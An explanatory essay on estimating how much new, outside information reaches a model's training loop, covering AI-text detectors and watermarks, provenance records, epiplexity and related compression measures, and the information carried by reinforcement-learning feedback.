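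A book printed in 1890 cannot contain a model's output, so its authorship is easier to settle. But even if the model never read the book, scanning it may add little new information. A chemistry primer could add many new sentences but few new facts about chemistry, because the loop may already have nearly all of them from other sources. A diary from the same year might add a great deal of new information.

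A log of a million dice throws comes from outside and contains about 2.58 million bits that nobody could have predicted, but those bits describe only the throws. A measure that just added up outside bits would rank the log above many textbooks. If someone replaced the log with the output of a pseudorandom generator, no feasible test of the numbers would detect the change.

Sensor readings can lose outside information when a model cleans them. Suppose a thermometer records 41 °C, but the model predicts about 31 °C, treats the reading as an error and replaces it. The stored value now reflects the model's prediction, and the loop has lost a surprising reading it could have learned from. When a model fills gaps in a record, the filled values likewise contain no information beyond the surviving readings and what was already in the model. Keeping the raw readings would solve both problems. SP 800-90B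 takes a similar approach by testing noise before conditioning.

Often nobody can establish how a text was produced. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award. A journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and the question was still open when the paper was written. Most web pages of unknown authorship will never get that much scrutiny. An overseer could treat them as NIST treats additional noise sources, allowing their use but not counting them towards the total. The resulting estimate of new information would be too low, but it would be hard to inflate.

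### Collection records and signatures

A physical explanation of how a noise source works can provide evidence that its output is random, which samples alone cannot. For text, the nearest equivalent is a record of where each document came from, when someone collected it and what happened to it afterwards.

Dates are the most useful evidence for old material. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, has published dated snapshots of the web since 2008, and a page in a snapshot from 2019 is very unlikely to contain a modern model's writing. The archive's date is better evidence than a date printed on the page, which the site's owner can change. But this older text is also the least likely to be new to a loop, because developers have been training on those snapshots for years. A recent date doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote a page.

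Digital signatures can protect a record from later changes. Bin Junaid's device signs a short description of a file's content, name, size and times, so the signature no longer matches if anyone alters the file afterwards. Before the device signs, the user compares eight characters on its screen with those on the computer's and presses a button.

The signature shows only that the device approved a particular description. The computer prepares that description, so malicious software could display a harmless file while sending the details of another. An attacker who needed the eight characters to match could find a suitable file after about four billion attempts, which Bin Junaid says takes little computation. Even a perfectly secure device would sign a model's essay if someone typed it in. Signing sensor data inside the instrument, before any model handles the reading, would give stronger evidence,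 but someone could still distort the reading by heating the thermometer.

### Watermarks and the traces they leave

A watermark uses the exception to the pseudorandom-generator argument, which is that anyone who knows the secret can recognise the stream. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme in which a secret key and the preceding token determine a pseudorandom "green" half of the vocabulary at each step. The sampling program slightly favours green tokens. A reader notices little, but someone with the key can count the green tokens.

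In 200 tokens of unmarked text, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.1. If 130 are green, the count is 4.2 standard deviations above the expected 100. A count that high would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts.

For a training loop, a developer's own watermark has an advantage over a general detector because it identifies text from that developer's models, which is the text most likely to add nothing new when it returns from the web. However, heavy paraphrasing can erase the watermark, and text without one may still have come from a model that doesn't use watermarks.

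Watermarks can also leave a trace in models that learn from marked text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on partly watermarked examples and checked whether the models had come to favour green tokens. With access to a model's weights, they could detect the training with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. An overseer could use this test to detect that a developer had unknowingly trained on recycled output. But the test works only after training, requires the watermark key, and would not measure how much information had come from elsewhere.

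### How often detectors are wrong

Without records or watermarks, an overseer must rely on detectors that analyse the text itself. Visokay and colleagues used two such detectors. Open Pangram is a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples of human and AI text. Binoculars needs no labelled examples and instead measures how predictable the text is to a pair of language models.

Their accuracy varies greatly with the kind of text. On a multilingual benchmark, Binoculars caught only 15.1% of the non-English AI text, so the researchers used it only for pages with some English. Open Pangram raised fewer false alarms than Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites. Missed AI text and false alarms both make a filter less useful. Suppose 17% of the pages in a set contain AI text, and a detector catches 15.1% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Removing every flagged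 page would lower the AI share only from 17% to about 15%.

Adding detectors helps less when they make the same mistakes. Visokay and colleagues did not count the commercial Pangram 4 as a separate reading because its errors were too similar to those of the open version.

An estimate for a whole collection can still be good when verdicts on single pages are unreliable, provided that the error rates are known. If a detector catches a share t of AI pages and wrongly flags a share e of human ones, and it flags a share f overall, then the true AI share is

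p = (f − e)/(t − e).

With f = 25%, t = 90% and e = 5%, the estimate is about 24%. If e were really 10%, it would be about 19%. The result therefore depends heavily on the false-alarm rate e, and measuring that rate requires pages that are certain to have been written by people. Visokay and colleagues took theirs largely from archive snapshots made before 2022, so their statistical method depends on the archive's record of when pages were collected.

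### How much of the web is AI-written

Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They let the error rates vary with properties such as language, site type and text length, then weighted the results to represent all pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They estimate that 24% of such pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share rose by 8.1 percentage points a year from January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

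| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most central sites in the web's link network | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

The narrow intervals probably understate the uncertainty. Even after correction, the estimates for 2019, well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, range from 0.8% to 4.9% depending on how central a site is. Some of that is presumably leftover detector error. The estimates also don't distinguish pages that a person wrote and a model edited from pages that a model wrote outright, though the two may differ greatly in how much outside information they contain.

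These figures cover every page in a snapshot, including old ones. The relevant figure for a loop that collects fresh text is the share among new pages, which can be very different. Suppose the overall AI-written share rose from 16% to 24% in a year. If half the pages were replaced that year and the rest stayed the same, 32% of the new pages would have to be AI-written. If only a quarter were replaced, the figure would be 48%. These are illustrations, since Visokay and colleagues do not estimate how quickly pages turn over.

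Studies of new text differ on how much of it involves AI. Visokay and colleagues report that Graphite, a search-marketing firm, found that the AI share of newly published English-language articles rose sharply at first, then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. A study of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 detected AI use in roughly 9% of them, mostly in small local papers. The results may differ because the studies examined different kinds of text and used different detectors.

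None of these estimates separates the output of one developer's models from the output of other developers' models. A developer that collected a representative sample of the web in August 2026 would know that about a quarter of the pages contained AI text, but would need its own logs or watermarks to tell how much of that text came from its own loop.

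## Measuring what a model can learn from new data

A developer with perfect records would know which documents came from outside the loop, but not how much its model could learn from them. The chemistry primer and the diary from 1890 would both count as external, though the loop may already contain nearly everything in the primer. The simplest way to tell them apart is to measure how well the current model predicts each one.

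### Surprisal under the current model

The developer runs the model over a document without training on it and adds up the surprisal of every token. This takes little extra compute, since training does the same calculation to get its loss. A page the model has memorised might average 0.2 bits per token, while a report on an unfamiliar subject might average 3 bits.

The four predictors in NIST's standard work in a similar way, and the standard uses only the result from the most successful one. A language model predicts text far better because it can use thousands of earlier tokens and what it learned in training, while the standard's Markov predictor looks back at most 16 samples and starts with no knowledge of language.

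NIST, however, scores its predictors mainly by how often they guess correctly. If a language model's top guess were right 40% of the time, that rule would give −log₂ 0.4, or 1.32 bits per token, even if the average surprisal were 3 bits. Average surprisal is more useful for new data, because multiplying it by the number of tokens gives the number of bits needed to record the text.

Relying on the best predictor also makes less sense here, because a text can be new to one model even if another predicts it easily. An entropy estimate, by contrast, has to hold up against a well-informed attacker. A stronger model is still useful for comparison. If the current model averages 3.0 bits per token on a text and a stronger one averages 2.4, at least 0.6 of those 3.0 bits are predictable in principle, unless the stronger model has memorised the text.

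### Why NIST's own estimators fit documents badly

An overseer could run the standard's estimators directly on the documents, without a language model, by treating the text as bytes. This would keep the data within the limit of 256 distinct values, but the estimators would mostly detect spelling patterns, since 16 bytes cover only two or three words.

They also need a million samples. A 1,000-word article has about 6,000 bytes, so the overseer would have to join about 170 articles and would get one figure for all of them.

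A more basic problem is that these estimators detect repetition only within the sample. If the space character makes up one byte in six, the most-common-value estimate is about 2.6 bits per byte, whether the articles report yesterday's events or are copies of pages the model was trained on a hundred times.

### Random strings score highest

Surprisal under the current model avoids these problems, but it overrates random data, as the simple count of outside bits did with the log of dice throws. A file of 1,000 random hexadecimal digits has a surprisal of about 4,000 bits, while a news report of the same length has only 1,000 bits if the model averages 1 bit per character.

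But training on a million such digits would not help a model predict the next one, whereas training on news reports might well improve its predictions of other reports. To distinguish the two, a measure has to account for how much the surprisal falls as the model learns.

### Splitting data into structure and noise

Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity in January 2026 to make this distinction precise. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Time-bounded entropy is the part of the data's information that stays unpredictable to that observer.

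Both definitions use a two-part code, which records data as a program that predicts them plus the details the program doesn't determine. For a million flips of a coin with a 75% chance of landing heads, a very short program can state that probability. Recording the actual flips then takes about 811,000 bits, so nearly all the information is noise. A longer program is worth using only if it saves more bits on the data than its extra length adds.

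Formally, let X be a random dataset of n bits, and let T(n) be the number of steps the observer can afford. A program P qualifies if it can calculate the probability of any given dataset, and generate datasets with those probabilities, within T(n) steps each. Among the qualifying programs, P* is the one with the shortest total code:

P* = arg min { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] },

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over possible datasets. Then

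S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity and H_T is the time-bounded entropy. Uniformly random data have almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program that treats every string as equally likely gives the shortest code. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 also has very little epiplexity, and its time-bounded entropy is close to zero.

### What the theorem says about pseudorandom data

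The limit on computing power matters most for pseudorandom generators. Let n be the length of a generator's output in bits, and ε the gap from the earlier definition. Theorem 9 in Finzi and colleagues states that, for an observer limited to feasible computation,

n − 2 − nε < H(output) ≤ n + c and S(output) ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. A million bits stretched from a 256-bit seed therefore have a time-bounded entropy of nearly a million bits, and their epiplexity is negligible.

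The proof uses the model as a test for randomness. If the model could compress the output, an overseer could test a string by checking whether the model gives it at least 2ᵗ times the average probability. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most one string in 2ᵗ can pass. A truly random string therefore passes with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ, and a pseudorandom one can pass only slightly more often. Summing over all values of t shows that the model saves at most about 1 + nε bits on average.

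Epiplexity assigns random strings a score near zero, which corrects the worst fault of surprisal. Like other tests that examine only the data, it cannot show whether the strings came from a stored seed.

The theorem also helps explain how AlphaZero could learn from its own games despite the data-processing inequality. Computation can produce data that is unpredictable to a limited observer or, in other cases, full of structure that the observer can learn.

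### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. The space needed to store a network's billions of parameters would greatly overstate how much it has learned, especially after a short training run, so they estimate the length of a description of the training process instead.

The easier of the two methods uses prequential coding, in which a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of data using its network's predictions, and the receiver decodes it using its own network. Both then train on that batch in exactly the same way, so their networks remain identical, and they move on to the next batch. The total number of bits sent is the sum of the training losses, with each loss measured before the network trains on that batch.

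Those bits pay for both the data and the trained network. To isolate the network's share, Finzi and colleagues subtract what the same data would cost under the final network:

|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)],

where Z_i is batch i, P_i is the network just before it trains on that batch, and P_M is the final network. On a graph, this is the area under the loss curve above its final value. Random data give a flat curve and no area. Very simple data give a curve that drops at once and then stays flat, so the area is small. A long, steady decline gives a large area.

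Researchers also have to set the computing limit. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and running it over a test set takes about 2N per token. For each limit, they look for the network size and training length that give the shortest two-part code.

The subtraction is a heuristic. Each code length is only an upper bound on the true minimum, so their difference need not be an upper bound on anything. A program of the estimated length also may not run within the time limit. The method is attractive because a developer can apply it to a loss curve it already has. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same area to estimate how complex a predictor is. Its method avoids retraining after every example by training on the data so far, encoding a whole block of new examples, and repeating.

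### A slower method with a valid code

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, explain why a prequential code is so long. On average it equals

Σ H(X_t) + Σ D(P_data‖P_t),

where H(X_t) is the entropy of each batch and D is the divergence of the current network from the data source. Even a perfect predictor has to pay the first term, because the code records exactly which data arrived.

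Requential coding avoids this by recording an equivalent training run. A teacher network trains on the real data. At each step, a student network generates candidate batches from its own predictions, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. The sender uses the teacher's probabilities to choose a candidate so that the chosen batch is distributed like a sample from the teacher. The code records only that candidate's number, and the student trains on the batch.

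The number of bits needed to encode a step is close to the divergence of the student from the teacher. If they differ by 0.01 bits per token over a batch of a million tokens, the divergence is 10,000 bits. Qiu and colleagues prove that the overhead beyond this divergence is at most 2 log₂(1 + 10,000) + 5.21, or about 32 bits.

Researchers can measure the length of a requential code without sending it, by sampling directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences. Sending it would be infeasible because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the divergence. In January, Finzi and colleagues estimated that the measurement takes 2 to 10 times as much computation as the prequential method. In July, Qiu and colleagues calculated that it takes 2.33 times the computation and twice the memory of ordinary training, or a third more computation than ordinary training if the teacher's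 checkpoints already exist. The prequential estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one, but the two usually rank datasets similarly.

If the teacher and the student are the same model, the divergence between them is zero and the method's code records almost nothing. By analogy, a model that trains on its own unfiltered output receives only sampling noise, however many tokens it generates. Selecting some outputs and rejecting others can add information.

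Some features of the requential code would complicate its use as a monitor. Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks had shorter codes than smaller ones at equal loss, so a change in model size between generations could look like a change in the data. The code also keeps growing when a network trains repeatedly on the same data and starts to memorise it. It never shrinks when a network forgets, so it measures what the network has learned over time, which may be more than the network retains.

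### Three cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues tested their measures on elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which one of 256 possible rules sets every cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained networks of many sizes to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting row, and estimated both quantities for a dataset of 100 million tokens.

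| Rule | A cell's next value | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | 1 if exactly one of these holds: the left neighbour is 1; the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | High | Low |
| 54 | 1 if exactly one of these holds: the cell is 1; at least one neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, the final row is just the starting row shifted 48 places, and the networks quickly learned to predict it. They made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, their loss fell slowly and kept falling with more computation as they learned regularities in how patterns move and collide.

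The starting row fully determines the final row under all three rules, so an observer with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about the final row. The three programs differ only in the rule number, yet one produces data that are easy to predict, another produces apparent noise, and the third produces a large amount of learnable structure. High epiplexity is therefore not evidence that data came from outside a loop, since none of the final rows contains any outside information beyond the starting row and the rule.

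Another experiment with rule 54 shows that epiplexity does not always rise with computing power. It rose at first, as networks learned more of the moving patterns. Past a certain budget it dropped abruptly, because the best network then wrote out 16 stages of the evolution and could probably simulate the rule directly. A fall in epiplexity between model generations could therefore mean that the data became poorer or that the newer model found a simpler explanation.

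### Text, chess and images

The researchers also compared three natural datasets of 5 billion tokens each, using networks of up to 160 million parameters and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by records of chess games and then small images. The images had the most total information, but over 99% of it was random, such as the exact shade of each pixel. Qiu and colleagues later obtained a ranking consistent with this one using their improved method, with text first, images second, and random strings and endlessly repeated strings far behind.

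For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with more parameters and data. With unlimited computing power, the estimated epiplexity of a dataset of n tokens approaches

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × n^(1−β),

where β and D₀ are constants fitted to each kind of data. Putting their constants into this formula and its counterpart for entropy gives the following limits for a trillion tokens.

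| Data | Epiplexity (billion bits) | Time-bounded entropy (billion bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 90 | 2,660 |
| Images as 32 × 32 learned codes | 14 | 4,800 |
| Video as 16 × 16 × 16 learned codes | 7.5 | 1,660 |
| Images as 32 × 32 pixels | 5 | 3,330 |

These are extrapolations from the prequential heuristic, and a token of video is hardly comparable to a token of text, but the gaps are large. For language, β is 0.285, so doubling the amount of text would raise the estimate by only 64%.

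Epiplexity also depends on the data's format. Two experiments used the same chess games, but in one the moves came before the final position, and in the other the position came first. Predicting the position from the moves is straightforward, but reconstructing the moves from the position is harder. The position-first data had higher epiplexity. After further training, the network trained on them was better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles. A developer could therefore raise the epiplexity of a loop's data by reformatting them, without adding outside information.

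Some evidence suggests that epiplexity tracks how useful data is. Finzi and colleagues reanalysed a method that selects training text whose loss is falling fastest. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 125 billion tokens, the selected text had higher epiplexity than an ordinary sample and led to better results on other tasks. They caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to that task.

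### A worked example with three streams

Suppose a developer trains its current model on three streams of a million tokens each. The first is random hexadecimal digits, and the model's loss stays at 4.0 bits per token. The second is text the model already knows, and the loss stays at 0.2. The third is field notes by biologists in a little-studied forest, and the loss falls in a straight line from 3.0 to 2.5.

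| Stream | Total surprisal (bits) | Area above the final loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 4,000,000 | 0 |
| Known text | 200,000 | 0 |
| Field notes | 2,750,000 | 250,000 |

For the field notes, the average loss is 2.75, which is 0.25 above the final value, so the area is 0.25 × 1,000,000 = 250,000 bits. Surprisal is highest for the random digits, but the area is largest for the field notes, the only stream from which the model learned anything that helped it predict further data.

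The area depends on how quickly the model learns as well as on how far the loss drops. If the loss had fallen to 2.5 within the first 100,000 tokens and then stayed there, the area would be only 25,000 bits. The developer should also shuffle the notes first, because if the simplest ones came last, the loss would fall even if the model learned nothing.

Estimates from successive batches cannot be added together either. Suppose a second million tokens of field notes reduced the loss from 2.5 to 2.0, again in a straight line. The estimate would be 250,000 bits for each batch measured separately, but 1,000,000 bits for both measured as one stream of two million tokens, because the lower final loss increases the area for the first batch. An overseer who wanted to compare generations would have to keep the batch size fixed and could not treat the sum of the estimates as a running total.

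### Starting from an already trained model

The example applied the area rule to a model that had already finished pretraining, whereas Finzi and colleagues start from untrained networks. This difference matters for a training loop because an encyclopedia has high epiplexity for an untrained network, and it would have the same epiplexity every time a developer fed it in, even if the model being trained had already learned its contents. An overseer needs to measure the structure that data add to what a given model m has already learned. Finzi and colleagues define this quantity, S_T(X | m), as the length of the best program when the program can use m as an input. They note that it could be used to identify which data would be most useful to a pretrained model, but they do not develop it.

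Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, come closer to a usable version. They want to know whether fine-tuning teaches a model something new or merely brings out an ability it already had. Their measure starts from any model, trained or untrained, and needs only training logs and a held-out test set:

EDL = (total loss on first seeing the n training examples) − n × (final model's average test loss).

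For the field notes, the final loss on notes held back from training is 2.5, so EDL is 2,750,000 − 2,500,000 = 250,000 bits, the same as the area. Using held-out data matters if the developer keeps training on the same notes. The model might learn to recite them perfectly while its loss on the held-out notes rises to 2.9, which would make EDL −150,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues interpret a negative average as a sign that training has made the model's general predictions worse.

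The paper proves that EDL averages zero for random labels, and that it is not negative on average as long as no training step is expected to worsen the model's predictions. The measured EDL depends on the training method, so comparisons between generations must use the same one. For example, a higher learning rate may reduce the final loss but increase the losses early on. The theory covers labels attached to given inputs, and extending it to free text, with each next token as the label, is an inference. The paper supports the theory with proofs and simplified models, and leaves experiments to a companion paper.

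A measure that gives zero for random labels will also give zero for many real facts. Suppose a laboratory supplies 10,000 newly measured melting points, each with a surprisal of 7 bits, and none of them helps to predict another. The loop receives 70,000 bits of outside information, and the model may memorise every value. But its loss stays flat on the first pass, and its predictions for other compounds do not improve, so both the area and EDL are zero. Learning about a rare subject raises them only slightly. If training saves 500 bits on each document about a new disease, and one test document in 1,000 is about it, the average improvement is half a bit per document.

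To detect whether a model has learned isolated facts, an overseer would have to question it about them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this with OLMo, a family of open language models, in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*. They further trained versions of the model saved at different stages of pretraining, mostly on biomedical abstracts. They mixed in 130 paragraphs of invented facts, then tested the models with 1,950 prompts. Versions from later in pretraining learned the invented facts less well and forgot more of their earlier knowledge.

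These models had only 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and current models may behave differently. If the effect persists, the same field notes could yield fewer bits in a later generation simply because the model learns less readily. Training a saved copy of an earlier model on both batches would help show whether a drop comes from the data or the model.

### Information added by the generating model

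An earlier approach looks at the model that writes synthetic data. Gan and Liu (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, define the information gain of a model M that responds to a prompt p as

ΔI = H(M(p)) − I(h(e_p); M(p)),

where h(e_p) is the part of the output that stems from the prompt. If an answer has 1,000 bits of entropy and shares 200 with that part, the gain is 800 bits. Gan and Liu prove an upper bound on the gap between a trained model's error on the synthetic data and its error on the real task. Other things being equal, a larger gain makes the bound smaller.

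Some of the 800 bits may be outside information if M belongs to another developer, but not if M is the loop's own model. A developer could raise ΔI by sampling more randomly, which would increase the entropy of the output without adding knowledge.

Gan and Liu tested their theory only on mixtures of bell-shaped distributions, because they lacked the computing power for language models. Synthetic data helped more when the generator covered parts of the target that the real sample did not cover, and less when the generator also covered irrelevant areas. This fits the view that the benefit comes from information that the generator has and the real sample lacks.

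*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, suggests a way to discount such internal sources. A simulator of financial crises can teach a risk model a lot, because the model sees only the simulated prices and has to learn the pattern behind them. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those prices can collapse, since the code already explains them.

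By analogy, an overseer could measure the structure in new data given everything the loop already holds, including its models and programs. Text computed from what the loop holds would tend to score low, provided that the observer could find the right program and had enough compute to run it. That condition is hard to meet because a loop's stored data can run to trillions of tokens. In the automaton experiments, Finzi and colleagues supplied a starting row of 64 cells as the known input.

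## Information that arrives as feedback rather than text

Epiplexity and excess description length measure what a model can learn from data it reads. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself and may receive only a score from outside the training loop. There is a simple argument that the model could never learn anything new about the world if the score also came from inside the loop.

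### The argument that a closed loop learns nothing new

Let M be a fact about the world, such as the melting point of a new alloy, and let D be everything the loop holds at the moment it closes, including its models, text and programs. From then on, nothing that depends on M enters the loop. The loop may draw random numbers, but these have nothing to do with the alloy. Its later output Y therefore depends on M only through D, and the data-processing inequality gives

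I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D).

Suppose D leaves eight melting points equally likely. After a hundred generations the models may all agree on one, but that answer will still have only a one-in-eight chance of being right.

Zenil and colleagues add that pure imitation gives a loop no direction in which to improve, because a successor trained on the current model's text reaches its lowest loss by copying that model exactly.

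The inequality is not in dispute. But a loop can become much more capable without gaining information about M, and many loops that look closed do receive information from outside.

### Computation can uncover what the data already imply

The inequality limits the information in the data, which may be far more than a model with limited computing power has extracted. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list of n positions that contains a single 1, at a random place, and 0s everywhere else. The list fully determines where the 1 is. A learner who can inspect only b positions gains, on average,

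log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b) bits.

In a list of 1,024 positions, the location of the 1 carries 10 bits. If the learner inspects 512 positions, half the time it finds the 1 and gains all 10 bits. Otherwise it halves the number of candidates and gains 1 bit. The average gain is therefore ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5 bits. For the same list, inspecting a single position yields about 0.011 bits on average, and inspecting 1,023 yields all 10.

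AlphaZero faced a much larger search. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number of positions at about 10⁴⁷. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by self-play alone, using one neural-network architecture, and became stronger than the leading programs in all three. The original paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while its conventional opponent Stockfish examined 70 million. The network had evidently learned a great deal about which positions were worth examining.

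A computer with unlimited time and memory could have worked out everything AlphaZero learned about chess from the rules alone. Finzi and colleagues point out that mathematicians also derive new knowledge from axioms without external information. But however long AlphaZero played, it could not learn facts that don't follow from the rules, such as the melting point of an alloy or the name of the world chess champion.

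Language models can improve in a similar way. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B a set of questions without answers. The model wrote up to eight solutions to each question, then checked them for consistency with the question, factual accuracy and correctness. It repeated each check up to five times, and a solution entered the training data only if it passed every time. At the largest setting, accuracy rose by 10.0 and 6.7 percentage points on two sets of competition mathematics problems. The paper's headline gain of 16.7 points appears to be the sum of these, not their average. In coding, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse, while training on filtered ones improved it, so the model could apparently recognise some of its own errors.

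That loop still received some outside information, because its questions came from an existing dataset and the researchers used benchmarks with known answers to choose which version of the model to keep.

### Many loops contain an independent judge

Zenil and colleagues distinguish loops that only imitate their own output from loops whose outputs are selected by something independent, such as a set of rules, a proof checker, a test suite, an experiment or a person. They put self-play in the second group, because the rules of chess and the definition of a win don't depend on what the model learns.

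If the judge has access to M, the closed-loop argument no longer applies. Suppose an engineer melts a sample of the alloy and tells the model whether its guess was too high. With well-chosen guesses, three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the melting point from the eight candidates, even though the engineer writes no training text.

A fixed evaluator also has limits. Zenil and colleagues note that a chess score defines a bounded task, whereas a system meant to improve across many fields may also have to improve its own evaluator. The more of its own evaluation the loop produces, the closer it comes to being closed again.

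### How many bits a judgement can carry

If a model's attempts pass with probability p, each pass-or-fail verdict carries at most

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass/fail result supplies an average of 1 bit when the pass rate is one half. At a pass rate of 2%, the average falls to about 0.14 bits, because a pass has a surprisal of 5.6 bits but happens only once in 50 attempts, and each failure has a surprisal of 0.03 bits. A person who picks the best of 16 answers supplies at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The table compares such judgements with a 1,000-token document that has a surprisal of 3 bits per token, or 3,000 bits in total.

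| Feedback | Maximum information (bits) | Judgements needed to match the document |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, 2% pass rate | 0.14 | about 21,200 |
| Pass or fail, 50% pass rate | 1 | 3,000 |
| Best of 16 answers | 4 | 750 |
| Full ranking of 16 answers | 44.3 | 68 |

The actual amount of outside information may be much lower. A judge who is right nine times in ten about evenly split answers supplies about 0.53 bits per verdict, like the witness to the coin flip. A reward model that is already part of the loop supplies no outside information, even if the model being trained can't predict its scores.

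Written criticism can carry more information than a pass or fail. A comment of 50 tokens at 3 bits each has a surprisal of 150 bits, but if a developer converts it to a pass or fail before training, at most 1 of those bits can reach the model. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arranges training methods by how much they compress such comments, from those that keep the full text to those that reduce it to a number.

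Checking one guess at a time is a slow way to learn a fact. Yueksel (2026) proves in *Verification with Transfer* that a learner who must be certain of a k-bit answer may need 2ᵏ − 1 checks if all answers are equally likely. For a 10-bit answer, that is 1,023 checks. If a document first supplies 5 of the 10 bits, 31 checks are enough. Checks are most informative once other information has narrowed the possibilities. The first check among 1,024 candidates yields about 0.011 bits, but a check between the last two yields a full bit.

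### Published estimates for reinforcement learning

*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) estimates that policy-gradient methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, provide about 1 bit per episode (one complete attempt at a task). These methods make an answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the average. Because the model wrote the answer itself, only the advantage can provide new information about the reward function. By the data-processing inequality, the update therefore carries no more information about that function than the entropy of the advantage, which is at most log₂ B bits if the advantage can take B different values.

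At 1 bit per episode, a run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each provides 320,000 bits. Schulman also gives a figure of 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. Both totals are upper limits. If only 2% of attempts passed, the first run's 320,000 pass/fail results would carry at most about 45,000 bits.

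The limit can be lower still if the judge compares each attempt with a stored answer, because all the verdicts together cannot convey more information than the answer key contains. If each of the 10,000 answers takes 20 bits to write down, the key contains 200,000 bits. A second run on the same problems adds no outside information, because the key has already entered the loop.

Schulman cautions that the estimate may apply only to policy-gradient methods, since other methods could learn more from each episode. A model that never earns a reward gets no information from the reward signal, because the advantage is always zero.

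The gap between reading and feedback is wider when measured per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of the run. A 10,000-token reasoning episode that ends in a pass or fail provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less. For a task that takes a million tokens, the ratio is 3 million. Schulman's figure for text is closer to 1 bit per token, which would cut these ratios to a third.

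These figures are a poor measure of how useful the bits are. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article notes that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely matters.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) limited how much a model could store from training. They give the information from k attempts at a problem as k × H(R) bits, where H(R) is the entropy of the reward R. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 school mathematics problems, with four attempts per problem in each of three passes, and changed only 13 numbers of 16 bits each. The 90,000 rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, but the trained numbers could hold only 208. The model still reached 91% accuracy, compared with 83% when they trained the same 13 numbers on example solutions.

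The size of the improvement is less clear because the original accuracy is 76% in the paper's text but 88.2% in its results table. The higher figure would reduce the gain from 15 points to about 3. In the same table, which covers training on harder problems, a 13-number (208-bit) update raised the average score on six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole model. An update that small has little room for new mathematics, so the training probably brought out abilities the model already had.

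### Self-play with a code executor

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended self-play to programming. One language model both proposed and solved tasks, starting from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. In each task, the model had to predict a program's output from its input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fitted several examples of inputs and outputs.

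Python ran the programs to establish the right answers and check the model's solutions. A correct solution earned a reward of 1. A proposed task earned 1 minus the model's average success rate on it, or 0 if the model always succeeded or always failed. This favours hard but solvable tasks, though not exactly the most informative ones. A task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, more than one solved half the time, but each verdict on it carries only 0.54 bits.

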